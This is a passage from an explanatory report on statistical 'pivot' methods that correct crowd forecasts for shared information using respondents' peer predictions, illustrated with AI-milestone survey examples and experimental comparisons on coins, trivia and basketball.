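It is called neutral because, in the least favourable case, an organiser should be indifferent between it and the mean. In the example it gives exactly the true date, 2036, because x was set to 0.5, and at that value the full correction is twice the gap.

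Rilling proves that in a large crowd, any pivot size ψ from 0 to 2 gives an expected squared error (the squared error averaged over many questions) no larger than the crowd mean's, whatever p and w are, and that no ψ above 2 guarantees this. The proof takes only a few lines and works by tracking the weight on the shared information.

The crowd mean gives s a weight of 1 − x. Each multiple of the gap that we add takes away a further x(1 − x). After a pivot of size ψ, the weight left on s is

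(1 − x) − ψx(1 − x) = (1 − x)(1 − ψx),

and the rest of the weight is on t̄. As the crowd grows, t̄ approaches the true value, so the only error that remains is the error in s, multiplied by this weight. For the crowd mean the multiplier is 1 − x. Pivoting therefore multiplies the crowd mean's error by 1 − ψx.

The pivot is no worse than the mean if 1 − ψx lies between −1 and 1, that is, if ψx lies between 0 and 2. Since x is at most 1, this is true for every crowd when ψ is at most 2. When ψ is larger than 2, the pivot is worse than the mean for any crowd with x above 2/ψ. For example, if x = 0.8, a pivot of three times the gap has an error 40% larger than the mean's, because 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4.

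Rilling states the result as an average over questions, but in the limit of a very large crowd it also holds for each individual question. The factor 1 − ψx multiplies the error in the shared information, regardless of that error's size or direction.

The next table applies the formulas to the same milestone for crowds with different private shares. The shared information points to 2048, and the true date is 2036.

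| Private share x | Crowd mean | Mean peer prediction | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2044.4 | 2046.9 | 2041.9 | 2039.4 |
| 0.5 | 2042.0 | 2045.0 | 2039.0 | 2036.0 |
| 0.67 | 2040.0 | 2042.7 | 2037.3 | 2034.7 |
| 0.8 | 2038.4 | 2040.3 | 2036.5 | 2034.6 |

With x = 0.8, the neutral pivot overcorrects to about 2034.6, which is 1.4 years too early. That is closer than the crowd mean, which is 2.4 years too late, but the minimal pivot is off by only half a year. The two pivots are equally accurate at x = 2/3. Below that, the neutral pivot is more accurate, but below x = 0.5 it too corrects too little.

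Rilling illustrates the least favourable case with a crowd in which p and w are both exactly 1, and writes that the mean and the neutral pivot would then both be off by the size of the gap. In a large crowd, however, that gap is zero, since x(1 − x) vanishes at x = 1, and both estimates are exactly right. The two errors instead become equal in size as x approaches 1. With x = 0.95, the crowd mean is 0.60 years too late and the neutral pivot 0.54 years too early. In the largest crowds, the neutral pivot is therefore a poor choice only when there was little error to begin with.

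Rilling argues that an organiser who knows nothing about the crowd should prefer the neutral pivot. If p and w are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, there is a 94% chance that x is below 2/3 and the neutral pivot is the more accurate of the two. There is an 85% chance that the neutral pivot still corrects too little.

Those percentages come from the assumed distributions, not from data about crowds. The product of two independent fractions tends to be small, so the assumption makes small private shares likely. If an organiser believes that every respondent has at least some private evidence, p is 1 and only w is uncertain. The chance that the neutral pivot is more accurate then falls to 67%, and the chance that it corrects too little falls to 50%. The theorem does not depend on these distributions.

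A pivot can also put the pooled forecast outside the range of the individual ones. Suppose everyone in the x = 0.5 crowd is a maven and the private clues run from 2028 to 2044. Each respondent averages a clue with the shared date of 2048, so the forecasts run from 2038 to 2046. The pivoted forecast is 2036, which no ordinary weighted average of the forecasts could produce. It is correct in this example because every individual forecast includes the same misleading shared date, though it can look like a mistake to someone who sees only those forecasts.

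### Who shares the private information

Palley and Soll considered three arrangements of private evidence. In the symmetric setting, everyone is a maven, so p = 1 and the private share is w. The hundred researchers who had all read one report were a symmetric crowd. In the nested-symmetric setting, the crowd includes both mavens with separate clues and laypeople with none. This is the general model used in the preceding pages, and Rilling proves the theorem for it.

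In the nested setting, the better-informed respondents all have the same extra evidence, so averaging their forecasts does not reduce the error in that evidence. Peker leaves the nested coins out of the main analysis of one set of experiments for this reason.

Suppose everyone has read a report pointing to 2048, and half the crowd has also read an equally reliable interview pointing to 2036. The interview readers answer 2042 and the others answer 2048, so the crowd mean is 2045. The interview readers know that half the crowd has seen the interview, so they predict a crowd mean of 2045. The others predict 2048, so the mean peer prediction is 2046.5. The minimal pivot gives 2043.5, and the neutral pivot gives 2042, which is the interview readers' answer.

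Only two pieces of evidence exist, so 2042 is the best forecast anyone could make. If the true date is 2036, this forecast will still be six years off, and no pivot can reliably do better. Pivoting here stops the uninformed half of the crowd from pulling the average back towards the report.

Rilling's theorem doesn't cover the nested setting, but the same algebra works if the better-informed respondents know that they have all seen the same information. The right pivot size is then 1/p instead of 1/x. A pivot of size ψ multiplies the crowd mean's distance from the best available forecast by 1 − ψp, so pivot sizes from 0 to 2 again do no harm on average. They can still make the forecast for a single question worse. If the interview was misleading and the milestone arrives in 2050, the neutral pivot moves the pooled forecast from five years too early to eight years too early.

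The DeepMind statement about a Millennium Prize Problem resembled this interview. Only some LEAP panellists seem to have known about it. A real panel probably combines the settings, with some evidence known to everyone, some shared within a company or a group of friends, and some known to only one person.

### What has to be true

The theorem is a statement about an idealised crowd. Put together, the model and the proof require all of the following:

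- Everyone starts from the same belief and sees the same public signal, so everyone knows s.
- Private signals are right on average, and their errors are independent of one another and of the error in s.
- Every maven has the same amount of private evidence.
- The best estimate is a weighted average of the pieces of evidence, and respondents use the correct weights.
- Respondents know p and w and know that the others reason as they do. Only the organiser lacks this knowledge.
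- Respondents report both answers honestly.
- Mistakes in reporting average zero and are independent between respondents.
- The crowd is large enough for those mistakes, and the errors in the private signals, to cancel out.
- The cost of a miss is its square, so a forecast that is two years early is as bad as one that is two years late.

Some of these matter much less than others. Mavens don't need equal amounts of private evidence. The private share can be read as the average weight the whole crowd gives to private evidence, with laypeople counted as zero. If people in a large crowd differ in how much they know, the formulas for f̄ and ḡ stay the same as long as everyone knows that average weight and those with more evidence don't lean systematically to one side.

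An organiser can encourage honest reporting. Peker shows that if respondents are paid for the accuracy of both answers, under a rule that rewards a person's true best estimate, nobody gains by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. In a survey about 2047, the organiser can't pay for accurate forecasts any time soon, but can pay for accurate peer predictions as soon as the survey closes, since the average forecast is known by then.

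The requirement that private signals be right on average matters much more. Pivoting shifts weight from the shared information to the private evidence, which helps only if the private evidence, once averaged, is more accurate. If most mavens in the earlier survey, with its crowd mean of 2042 and mean peer prediction of 2045, work at AI companies where early internal results tend to look better than they turn out to be, their clues might average 2036 when the true date is 2045. The crowd mean would then be three years too early, the minimal pivot six and the neutral pivot nine. The organiser could not detect this from the two averages, because they are the same as when the private evidence was right.

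Real respondents don't know p and w either. Rilling acknowledges this, and that people can't be expected to separate private information from public information, but treats the resulting deviations as random errors that average zero. People may instead misjudge their colleagues in a consistent direction. If mavens assume that everyone else sees the question exactly as they do, they give their own forecast as their peer prediction. The gap is then zero, so the pivot leaves the pooled forecast uncorrected but makes it no worse.

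The opposite mistake, underestimating what others know, can make pivoting do harm. Suppose that in the crowd with x = 0.8, whose mean forecast is 2038.4, each maven believes that nobody else has any private evidence. They all predict that the others will say 2048. The gap grows from about two years to 9.6, so the minimal pivot gives 2028.8 and the neutral pivot gives 2019.2. Both are much further from the true date, 2036, than the crowd mean is. Pivots of up to 2 are therefore guaranteed to do no harm, whatever p and w are, only if respondents have a roughly accurate idea of what their colleagues know.

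Random errors matter less, but a pivot magnifies them. In Rilling's proof, the variance from mistakes in the peer predictions grows with ψ² and shrinks as the crowd gets larger. If a hundred mavens make peer predictions with random errors of about ten years, those errors add a typical error of one year to the minimal pivot and two years to the neutral pivot. At x = 0.5, the neutral pivot also doubles the effect of random errors in the forecasts themselves, compared with the crowd mean. Errors of this size may be acceptable when the gap is three years, but not when it is six months.

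The last requirement on the list depends on how the forecast will be used. With x = 0.8, the neutral pivot was closer to the truth than the mean was, but it erred in the opposite direction. That might suit a regulator who would much rather be ready too soon than too late, but it might not suit an investor with a loan to repay. Rilling leaves it to future research to design pivots for cases where erring in one direction is worse than erring in the other.

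The online companion to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* works out three cases where combining evidence by weighted averages is exactly right. They are a quantity whose errors follow the normal bell curve, the success rate in a series of repeated trials such as coin flips, and a positive quantity that follows a gamma distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The probability of a single event falls under the second case, as a series with one trial. Even then, the evidence has to consist of other trials of the same process, and a one-off event such as the first AI proof of a famous conjecture doesn't have any.

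For yes-or-no events, Kong uses a model in which each forecaster's evidence is independent of the others' once the outcome is fixed. In this model, the best way to combine the forecasts isn't a weighted average, so a pivot can't reproduce it exactly. Kong compares rules for combining two forecasts by how far the combined forecast can be, in the worst case, from the forecast of someone who saw all the evidence. Every rule that doesn't use peer predictions can miss by at least 15 percentage points, while Kong constructs a rule that uses them and misses by at most about five.

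## What pivoting can correct when everyone has read the same sources

When nearly all of a crowd's information is shared, the minimal and neutral pivots move the crowd mean in the right direction but correct little of its error. A pivot large enough to remove the whole error would also magnify the random mistakes in people's answers until they were as large as that error. Pivoting works better if people draw different conclusions from the same report, because independent interpretations can partly substitute for private information.

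### A private share of one-twentieth

Nobody knows the private share for any survey about AI, but LEAP's could be small. The panel has 339 experts, and 20 of those who completed its first three surveys worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 were the only mavens, p would be 0.06. Even if they gave their unpublished evidence five-sixths of the weight, x would be only 0.05.

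A crowd in which everyone is a maven can have the same private share. Someone who has watched 20 coin flips alone and 20 with everyone else gives the private flips half the weight. If she had watched 380 with everyone else, she would give the private flips one-twentieth of the weight. Accumulating public evidence about AI can lower x in the same way, even if people's private evidence is as good as before.

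In the earlier milestone example, shared information points to 2048 and private clues average 2036, the true date. With x = 0.05, the crowd mean is 2047.4 and the mean peer prediction is 2047.97, a gap of about seven months. The minimal pivot gives 2046.8, which removes 5% of the crowd mean's 11.4-year error, and the neutral pivot gives 2046.3, which removes 10%. Removing the whole error would require a pivot of 20 times the gap.

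Rilling doesn't calculate this case, but it follows from the result that a pivot of size ψ multiplies the mean's error by 1 − ψx. The same formula gives the errors, in years, for other private shares:

| Private share x | Size of gap | Crowd mean's error | Minimal pivot's error | Neutral pivot's error | Pivot size for full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.24 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 50 |
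| 0.05 | 0.57 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.52 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2 |

As x falls, the mean's error grows and the gap shrinks, so the two pivots help least when the mean needs the most help.

A crowd can have a lot of private evidence even when each person's private share is small. Suppose 300 respondents have each seen one private observation and the same 19 shared ones. Someone who saw all 319 observations would give the private ones 94% of the weight and forecast 2036.7. But each respondent gives their own private observation so little weight that it barely affects the averages.

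In another crowd, x might be close to zero because nobody knows anything that the others don't. The mean is then already the best forecast available. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* similarly argues that the arithmetic mean represents shared information optimally and under-represents only private information, so it can work well when forecasters rely on very similar information. The mean could still be 12 years off, but no way of combining the answers would correct that error.

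### Multiplying the gap by twenty

If the organiser knew that x was 0.05, they would have reason to choose a pivot of 20, but a survey measures the gap imprecisely. The gap is the average of each respondent's forecast minus their own peer prediction, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n. If the standard deviation is ten years and there are 300 respondents, the standard error is 0.58 years, as large as the gap itself. About one survey in six would produce a gap with the wrong sign, in which case any pivot would move the forecast later, away from the true date.

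The noise hardly matters for small pivots. It adds a typical error of 0.6 years to the minimal pivot and 1.2 years to the neutral pivot, which is small next to errors of more than ten years. With a pivot of 20, it adds 11.5 years. That estimate is right on average, but in any one survey it typically misses by as much as the crowd mean did. About a third of the time, it would fall before mid-2024 or after mid-2047.

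The best compromise in this example is a pivot of about 10, which removes half the bias and reduces the typical error to 8.1 years. But to find it, the organiser would need to know the private share, the amount of noise and roughly how wrong the shared information was.

A larger survey would reduce the noise in the full correction, but cutting it to one year would take 40,000 respondents. The 1,714 answers behind AI Impacts's 2047 date would reduce it from 11.4 years to 4.8, but that would be an improvement only if x were 0.05. If x were 0.1, a pivot of 20 would turn a forecast that was 10.8 years too late into one that was 10.8 years too early.

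Most of this noise would come from how people answer rather than from a lack of evidence. Suppose all 300 respondents followed the model exactly, each with one private observation and 19 shared ones, and that the shared information typically misses by 12 years. A single private observation would typically miss by 52 years, but each respondent would give it so little weight that the differences between forecast and peer prediction would have a standard deviation of only 2.5 years. The noise in the full correction would then be about 2.9 years. For the differences to have a standard deviation of ten years, respondents would have to do things like round to the nearest decade or guess carelessly at what their colleagues think. A better questionnaire might reduce some of these errors.

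### Choosing a prior for the private share

Rilling's 94% chance that the neutral pivot beats the minimal pivot is based on treating every value of p and of w as equally likely. Under that assumption, x averages 0.25 and has only a one-in-five chance of being 0.05 or less.

An organiser who has printed the same figures beside every question has reason to expect a smaller x. Suppose the organiser still has no idea how many respondents are mavens, but thinks w, the weight a maven gives private evidence, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Then x can't exceed 0.2, and in a large crowd the neutral pivot is certain to be more accurate than the minimal pivot.

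That certainty has little practical value, because the probability that one pivot beats another doesn't measure how much either will help. Under Rilling's assumption, the neutral pivot removes on average 40% of the crowd mean's error and the minimal pivot removes 25%. Under the new assumption, the figures fall to 10% and 5%. An organiser who knows that respondents share their sources can therefore be more confident that the neutral pivot is better than the minimal pivot, but has less to gain from choosing it.

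### Reading the same report differently

If respondents followed the model with x = 0.05, the forecasts in the crowd of 300 would have a standard deviation of only 2.6 years. Answers to AI surveys vary much more, even when the organisers give everyone the same background notes. Either people are inconsistent, or they draw different conclusions from the same material.

*Interpreted and generated signals* (Hong and Page, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of private information. A generated signal is a noisy observation of the thing to be predicted, like a private set of coin flips. An interpreted signal is a prediction someone makes by applying a personal model to the features of the situation. In the version in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012), an outcome depends on many attributes and each person's model uses only some of them. People who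 look at the same attributes make the same predictions, and so the same mistakes, while people who look at different ones tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose an AI milestone arrives by 2036 if and only if at least two of three things go well: chip supply, algorithms and training data. Each independently has a 50% chance of going well. Three researchers have all read the same report, which correctly describes all three factors, but one judges only by chips, another only by algorithms and the third only by data. Each researcher is right three times out of four. No two are ever wrong together, because at most one factor can go against the outcome, so a majority vote is always right. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right only 84% of the time.

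Hong and Page prove that independent interpreted signals are negatively correlated in their correctness, as in the example above. They also show that conditional independence, where people's signals are unrelated once the outcome is fixed, is a reasonable assumption for generated signals but an unlikely one for interpreted signals. The pivoting model makes a similar assumption about private evidence. Interpretations can violate it, which helps when people attend to different things and hurts when they attend to the same things.

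Researchers' own interpretations of a shared source can serve as the private signals in the pivoting formulas. Suppose they all read a report whose headline gives 2048, and each also works through the data in its appendix and arrives at a different date. Those dates have independent errors and average 2036, which is the true date. Each researcher gives the headline half the weight, so the private share is 0.5 even though nobody has seen a private document, and the crowd mean is 2042. If they all expect their colleagues' analyses to come out near their own forecasts, as mavens do, the mean peer prediction is 2045 and the neutral pivot gives 2036.

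The algebra works because the interpretations are right on average, their errors are independent, and each person expects other people's interpretations to resemble their own conclusions. It works whether or not the underlying evidence is secret, so a common reading list doesn't force x to be near zero. This is an inference from the formulas, and Rilling doesn't prove it.

Disagreement doesn't guarantee that forecasters have useful private information either. If the researchers had only skimmed the appendix, their dates could be just as spread out around the headline's 2048 and contain nothing that would correct the error. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) argues that forecasters often differ more because of their thinking or information than because of measurement noise. Some of the spread is still noise, as it was among the *Time*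 magazine managers, who weighed the same five facts inconsistently.

People can also stop interpreting information independently when they learn from each other. Hong and colleagues simulated groups that predicted a good or bad outcome by majority vote, with a penalty for each attribute an individual considered. In some simulations individuals improved their models alone, and in others they could copy someone more successful. Copying made the majority less accurate. The most accurate groups were made up of individuals who learned alone and were rewarded more for being right when others were wrong, but their members were individually the least accurate.

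Something similar could happen among AI forecasters who all learn to extend METR's trend line. Each may become a better forecaster, but a hundred people applying the same method to the same data series share a single interpretation. The method has become part of the shared information, and x falls even though nobody has learned a new fact about AI.

Pivoting also depends on people being unsure what their colleagues will say. If every respondent already knew the crowd mean, they would all give it as their peer prediction, and the gap would be zero however wrong the shared information was. Published surveys reduce this uncertainty, because anyone who remembers AI Impacts's 2047 date can repeat it when asked what other researchers think. If opinion has moved since then, the gap measures that movement, and the minimal pivot moves the forecast further in the same direction. This adjustment is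 close to what Kim, Lim and Shaw proposed for company earnings, but it has little to do with private evidence.

### Four months of argument

The XPT came close to testing whether people disagree about AI because they know different facts. Specialists and superforecasters had four months to discuss their forecasts and an incentive to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. If the disagreement had come mainly from facts that only one side knew, sharing them should have brought the forecasts closer together.

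Karger and colleagues write that the result would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future and updating as Bayesians. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by being wrong. As support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These proponents also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be, so months of discussion had not made everyone's views common knowledge.

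But people can reason carefully and still fail to converge. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, study people who update their beliefs correctly but use different simplified models of the world. In one of their examples, extended here to two experts, an event happens only if two conditions both hold, and each condition holds half the time. One expert thinks only the first condition matters, and the other thinks only the second does. When both conditions hold, the event is certain, but each expert gives it a 50% chance, because that is how often it has happened when her own condition held. Neither expert changes her forecast after hearing the other's, because each already knows everything she considers relevant.

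The average is 50% and the right answer is 100%, outside the range of the two forecasts. A pivot can produce an answer outside that range, but only if the average forecast differs from the average peer prediction. If both conditions are public and each expert knows how the other thinks, each will correctly predict the other's 50%, so there is no difference. If each expert knows how the other thinks but not whether the other's condition holds, she thinks the other is equally likely to say 50% or 0%, so her peer prediction is 25%. The neutral pivot then gives 100%. Pivoting can correct for the fact each expert is missing in this case, but not for the way of thinking each is missing when both conditions are public.

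Mailath and Samuelson find that a crowd does well when its members' models lead them to interpret their information similarly enough, even if that information is widely dispersed. This is in tension with the work of Hong and colleagues, in which crowds do well because their members think differently. Different models help if their errors cancel, but if every model leaves out something important, the average can leave it out too.

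The XPT disagreement persisted after participants exchanged arguments, so it looks more like a difference of interpretation than of facts. Those interpretations may not have been independent, though. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) describes a later study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If each group largely shares one way of reading the evidence, the study contains closer to two independent interpretations than 22.

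With two camps, the average depends heavily on whom the organiser invites. A panel split evenly between them would average about 10%, while one with only a fifth of its members in the concerned camp would average about 4%. Any pivot starts from that average, and the two survey answers don't show which mix of camps is right.

Accuracy records do not yet show which camp reads evidence better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. As the questions about 2030 resolve, the institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about longer-range risks.

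### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

Surveys that ask for ranges can separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty. Between October 2025 and February 2026, about 120 economists and AI specialists forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. If we pick one of these experts at random, then pick an outcome at random from the range that expert considers possible, part of the variance in the outcome comes from individual uncertainty and the rest from differences between experts.

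For economic growth, disagreement made up 16% of the variance for 2030 and 27% for 2050. For the share of adults working or looking for work, it made up 14% for 2030 and 52% for 2050. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each case. Nearly all of the disagreement remained when everyone assumed the same pace of AI progress, so it was mainly about how AI would affect the economy. On that question, interpretation probably matters more than inside news from a laboratory.

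The pivoting model links these percentages to w, the weight on private evidence. Suppose everyone is a maven with m shared observations and ℓ private ones, and a single observation has variance V. Each person's own uncertainty has variance V/(m + ℓ). The forecasts vary around their average with variance w²V/ℓ, which equals w·V/(m + ℓ), so the ratio of disagreement to individual uncertainty is w. For growth in 2030, that ratio is 16 to 84, so w would be about 0.19. For growth in 2050, w would be about 0.36.

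These values are more encouraging than 0.05. With x = 0.19, the neutral pivot would remove 38% of the crowd mean's error. But the calculation assumes that all disagreement reflects independent evidence that is right on average, so careless answers would make w look larger than it is. Unpredictable events make w look smaller, because they make everyone less certain without making them disagree.

For labour-force participation in 2050, the ratio is about 1.08, which is impossible in the model because w can't exceed 1. If people start from the same beliefs and use their evidence correctly, disagreement can't account for more than half of the variance. At least some of these experts must have given ranges that were too narrow, answered inconsistently or used different models of the economy. Their disagreement therefore can't all come from the private evidence that pivoting needs.

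### When the private evidence has a common bias

Rilling's proof assumes that private signals are right on average. Suppose instead that they share a bias b. As more signals are added, their average then approaches θ + b rather than the true value θ. This could happen if every laboratory tests its unpublished models on the same kind of benchmark, one that understates what the models can do in real work. Each result would be new and private, but all of them would make the milestone look further away than it is.

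A pivot now moves the estimate towards θ + b. Let e be the error in the shared information, s − θ. If W is the weight left on s after the pivot, the remaining error in a large crowd is

W·e + (1 − W)·b, with W = (1 − x)(1 − ψx).

The full correction makes W zero, which leaves an error of exactly b.

If b and e have the same sign, both pivots still improve on the crowd mean when b is smaller than e, but do worse than it when b is larger. Suppose the shared information points to 2048 and the private clues average 2060, but the true date is 2036. With x = 0.3, the crowd mean is 2051.6, the minimal pivot gives 2054.1 and the neutral pivot gives 2056.6. A smaller private share reduces both the harm and the benefit of pivoting. With x = 0.05, the three estimates are 2048.6, 2049.2 and 2049.7.

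If the two errors have opposite signs, a small pivot can help while a larger one overshoots. Suppose the clues average 2030, six years too early, and x is 0.5. The crowd mean is 2039, three years too late. The minimal pivot moves the forecast closer to the truth, to 2034.5, but the neutral pivot moves it further away, to 2030. In general, the neutral pivot does harm when the size of b, divided by the size of e, exceeds (1 − x)² / [1 − (1 − x)²]. At x = 0.5, this happens when the private bias is more than a third the size of the shared error. At x = 0.05, the private bias must be more than nine times as large as the shared error.

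Pivoting cannot distinguish people who independently think of the same bad argument from people with good private evidence, so it can make a forecast worse. On the Cybench question from the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. Suppose the mean was also 62%, and that respondents who thought companies would hold back high scores expected others to overlook this argument. They might have guessed that the average forecast would be 66%. The minimal pivot would then give 58% and the neutral pivot 54%, both further from the outcome.

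Pivoting can't correct a bias that affects both survey answers equally. If a belief shifts the average forecast and the average peer prediction by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and the pivoted estimate shifts by that amount too. In the coin experiments described in the online companion to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, both answers drifted towards 50%, perhaps because some participants already believed that coins are fair. The minimal pivot worked best for coins that landed heads about half the time, and less well for coins that nearly always landed on one side. An assumption that AI researchers all hold, and expect their colleagues to hold, would go uncorrected for the same reason.

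### Insiders with the same unpublished result

Colleagues at one AI company may all know about the same unpublished result, in which case counting them as separate mavens exaggerates how much private evidence they have. The 20 LEAP panellists from five companies might have closer to five private signals than 20. If each signal is typically off by ten years, the average of 20 independent signals would typically be off by 2.2 years, and the average of five by 4.5 years.

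In the extreme case, the nested setting, all the insiders know the same thing. Suppose 15 of 300 respondents have seen an unpublished result that points to 2036 and is as reliable as the public information, which points to 2048. The insiders answer 2042 and everyone else answers 2048, so the crowd mean is 2047.7. The minimal pivot gives 2047.4 and the neutral pivot 2047.1. The right pivot size in this setting is 1/p, where p is the insiders' share of respondents, so reaching 2042, the best forecast that the evidence supports, takes a pivot of 20.

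That forecast depends heavily on one result. Adding more insiders who have seen the same result would make the gap easier to measure but wouldn't make the result more reliable.

In the nested coin experiments, all the better-informed participants saw the same extra flips. In Rilling's analysis, the crowd mean had a typical error of 9.3 percentage points, and the minimal and neutral pivots each reduced it to 8.5. The oracle pivot, chosen after the true answers were known, was about 1.5 times the gap and still left an error of 8.4 points.

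## How pivoting has performed in experiments

Pivoting has beaten the plain average in most published tests, but the size of the gain has varied widely. The minimal and neutral pivots both removed nearly 30% of the typical error when every participant had a private sample of coin flips. They removed 3% or less when people forecast basketball games, a task much more like forecasting AI.

Palley's dissertation reports the method's first tests: one experiment that controlled what participants knew and two in real-world contexts. Rilling later compared the crowd mean and both pivots on twelve datasets, including data from the coin and grocery-price studies in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*.

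### Coins with known odds

In the coin study, online participants predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin and what the other participants would predict on average. Everyone first saw the same sample of flips. The experimenters then showed extra flips to some or all participants to recreate the symmetric, nested-symmetric and nested settings. The main experiment used 24 coins in each setting, and 101 to 125 people judged each coin. A follow-up used much smaller crowds and varied how participants were paid.

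The experimenters had chosen the coin flips, so they could compare the answers people gave with ideal ones. In the online companion to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, this comparison showed that people's answers drifted towards 50%, which made the minimal pivot less effective for lopsided coins.

Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the shared flips all come up heads, and the private share is 0.5. Ideal participants would forecast 95% on average and expect the average forecast to be 97.5%, so the minimal pivot would give 92.5%, half as far from the truth as the crowd mean. If both averages drift a fifth of the way back to 50%, they become 86% and 88%. The crowd mean is then already below 90%, and the minimal pivot lowers it further, to 84%.

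If a fair coin's shared flips come up heads 60% of the time, the same drift turns 55% and 57.5% into 54% and 56%. The minimal pivot then gives 52%, which still halves the error. Making probabilities more extreme, the usual correction for underconfidence, should show the opposite pattern and help most with very lopsided coins.

Peker ran similar coin experiments to test whether people notice the shared-information problem. Everyone saw the same ten flips, and some participants saw ten more of their own. When Peker paid these better-informed participants for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own forecast, they gave more weight to their private flips. They seem to have realised that the rest of the group would rely too heavily on the shared ones. This was unusually easy to see in one version, where the rest of the group were computer agents that used only the shared flips.

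### Twelve datasets

Besides coins, Rilling's comparison covers four kinds of task. In the grocery study, 49 people estimated the prices of ten pictured items. In the calorie study, from *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, between 68 and 107 people estimated the calories in 36 pictured foods. For the trivia questions, about 90 people judged the probability that each of 500 US school-level science statements was true, such as that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. In the basketball studies, between 48 and 165 people forecast the winners of games in the US college tournament.

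Rilling measures each method's typical error by squaring its errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Errors are in percentage points for coins and in calories for food. For trivia and basketball, the scale runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5. The last two columns give the pivot size that would have worked best, called the oracle pivot, and the error it would have left.

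| Dataset | Questions | Crowd mean | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Oracle pivot | Error with oracle pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, symmetric | 72 | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 | 1.5 | 4.98 |
| Coins, nested-symmetric | 24 | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 | 2.9 | 8.94 |
| Coins, nested | 24 | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 | 1.5 | 8.44 |
| Grocery prices | 10 | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 | 7.8 | 6.14 |
| Calories | 36 | 419 | 399 | 382 | 5.7 | 353 |
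| Trivia, level 1 | 100 | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.238 | 3.5 | 0.216 |
| Trivia, level 2 | 100 | 0.385 | 0.343 | 0.308 | 4.0 | 0.278 |
| Trivia, level 3 | 100 | 0.428 | 0.394 | 0.364 | 5.1 | 0.321 |
| Trivia, level 4 | 100 | 0.459 | 0.439 | 0.423 | 5.4 | 0.398 |
| Trivia, level 5 | 100 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 | 5.7 | 0.393 |
| Basketball, round of 16 | 24 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 | 5.7 | 0.414 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 96 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 1.6 | 0.431 |

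Both pivots beat the mean in every row. The neutral pivot's improvement was statistically significant in ten of the twelve rows, all except the nested coins and the basketball round of 16. Rilling counts p-values below 0.1 as significant, which is more lenient than the 0.05 many researchers use. The rows also aren't twelve independent tests, because all five trivia levels come from one study.

Rilling also tried the median, a trimmed average and two other, more elaborate methods that use peer predictions. The neutral pivot was the most accurate of all seven methods in eight of the twelve datasets. Surprising overshoot, which selects one respondent's forecast as the crowd's answer, was the most accurate in the other four.

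The coin results fit the theory well. The model predicts a larger best pivot in the nested-symmetric setting than in the symmetric one, because adding participants who have no private flips lowers the private share. The best pivot was 2.9 in the nested-symmetric setting and 1.5 in the symmetric one. This difference also explains why the two pivots were almost equally accurate in the symmetric setting, while the neutral pivot was clearly better once some participants knew less than others.

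Grocery prices and calories are a harder test than the coin experiments, where participants could form a reasonable idea of what other people had seen. Nobody has as good an idea of what strangers know about groceries. The minimal pivot still reduced the typical error by 7% for groceries and 5% for calories, and the neutral pivot reduced it by 13% and 9%. Pivoting can evidently help even when people know less about the rest of the crowd, although ten grocery items are too few to show how much it usually helps.

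On trivia, the neutral pivot reduced the error by 25% at level 1 but by only 8% at levels 4 and 5, where the crowd did little better than answering 50% every time. Trivia suits pivoting because some people know the answer and realise that others may not. Someone who is sure that a statement is true might expect the average answer to be only 65%. When enough people answer like this, the crowd mean is further from 50% than the mean peer prediction, and the pivot moves it further still.

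Some of the gain on trivia may come from correcting underconfidence rather than shared-information bias. Every statement is either true or false, so moving the average probability towards the correct answer always improves the score. Rilling's comparison doesn't include a method that makes probabilities more extreme without using peer predictions, so it can't separate the two effects.

### Basketball

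The basketball forecasts were about real future events, and most of what people know about college teams is public. In the round of 16, the crowd mean had a typical error of 0.436, the minimal pivot 0.429 and the neutral pivot 0.423. In the round of 64, the errors were 0.434, 0.431 and 0.431, in the same order.

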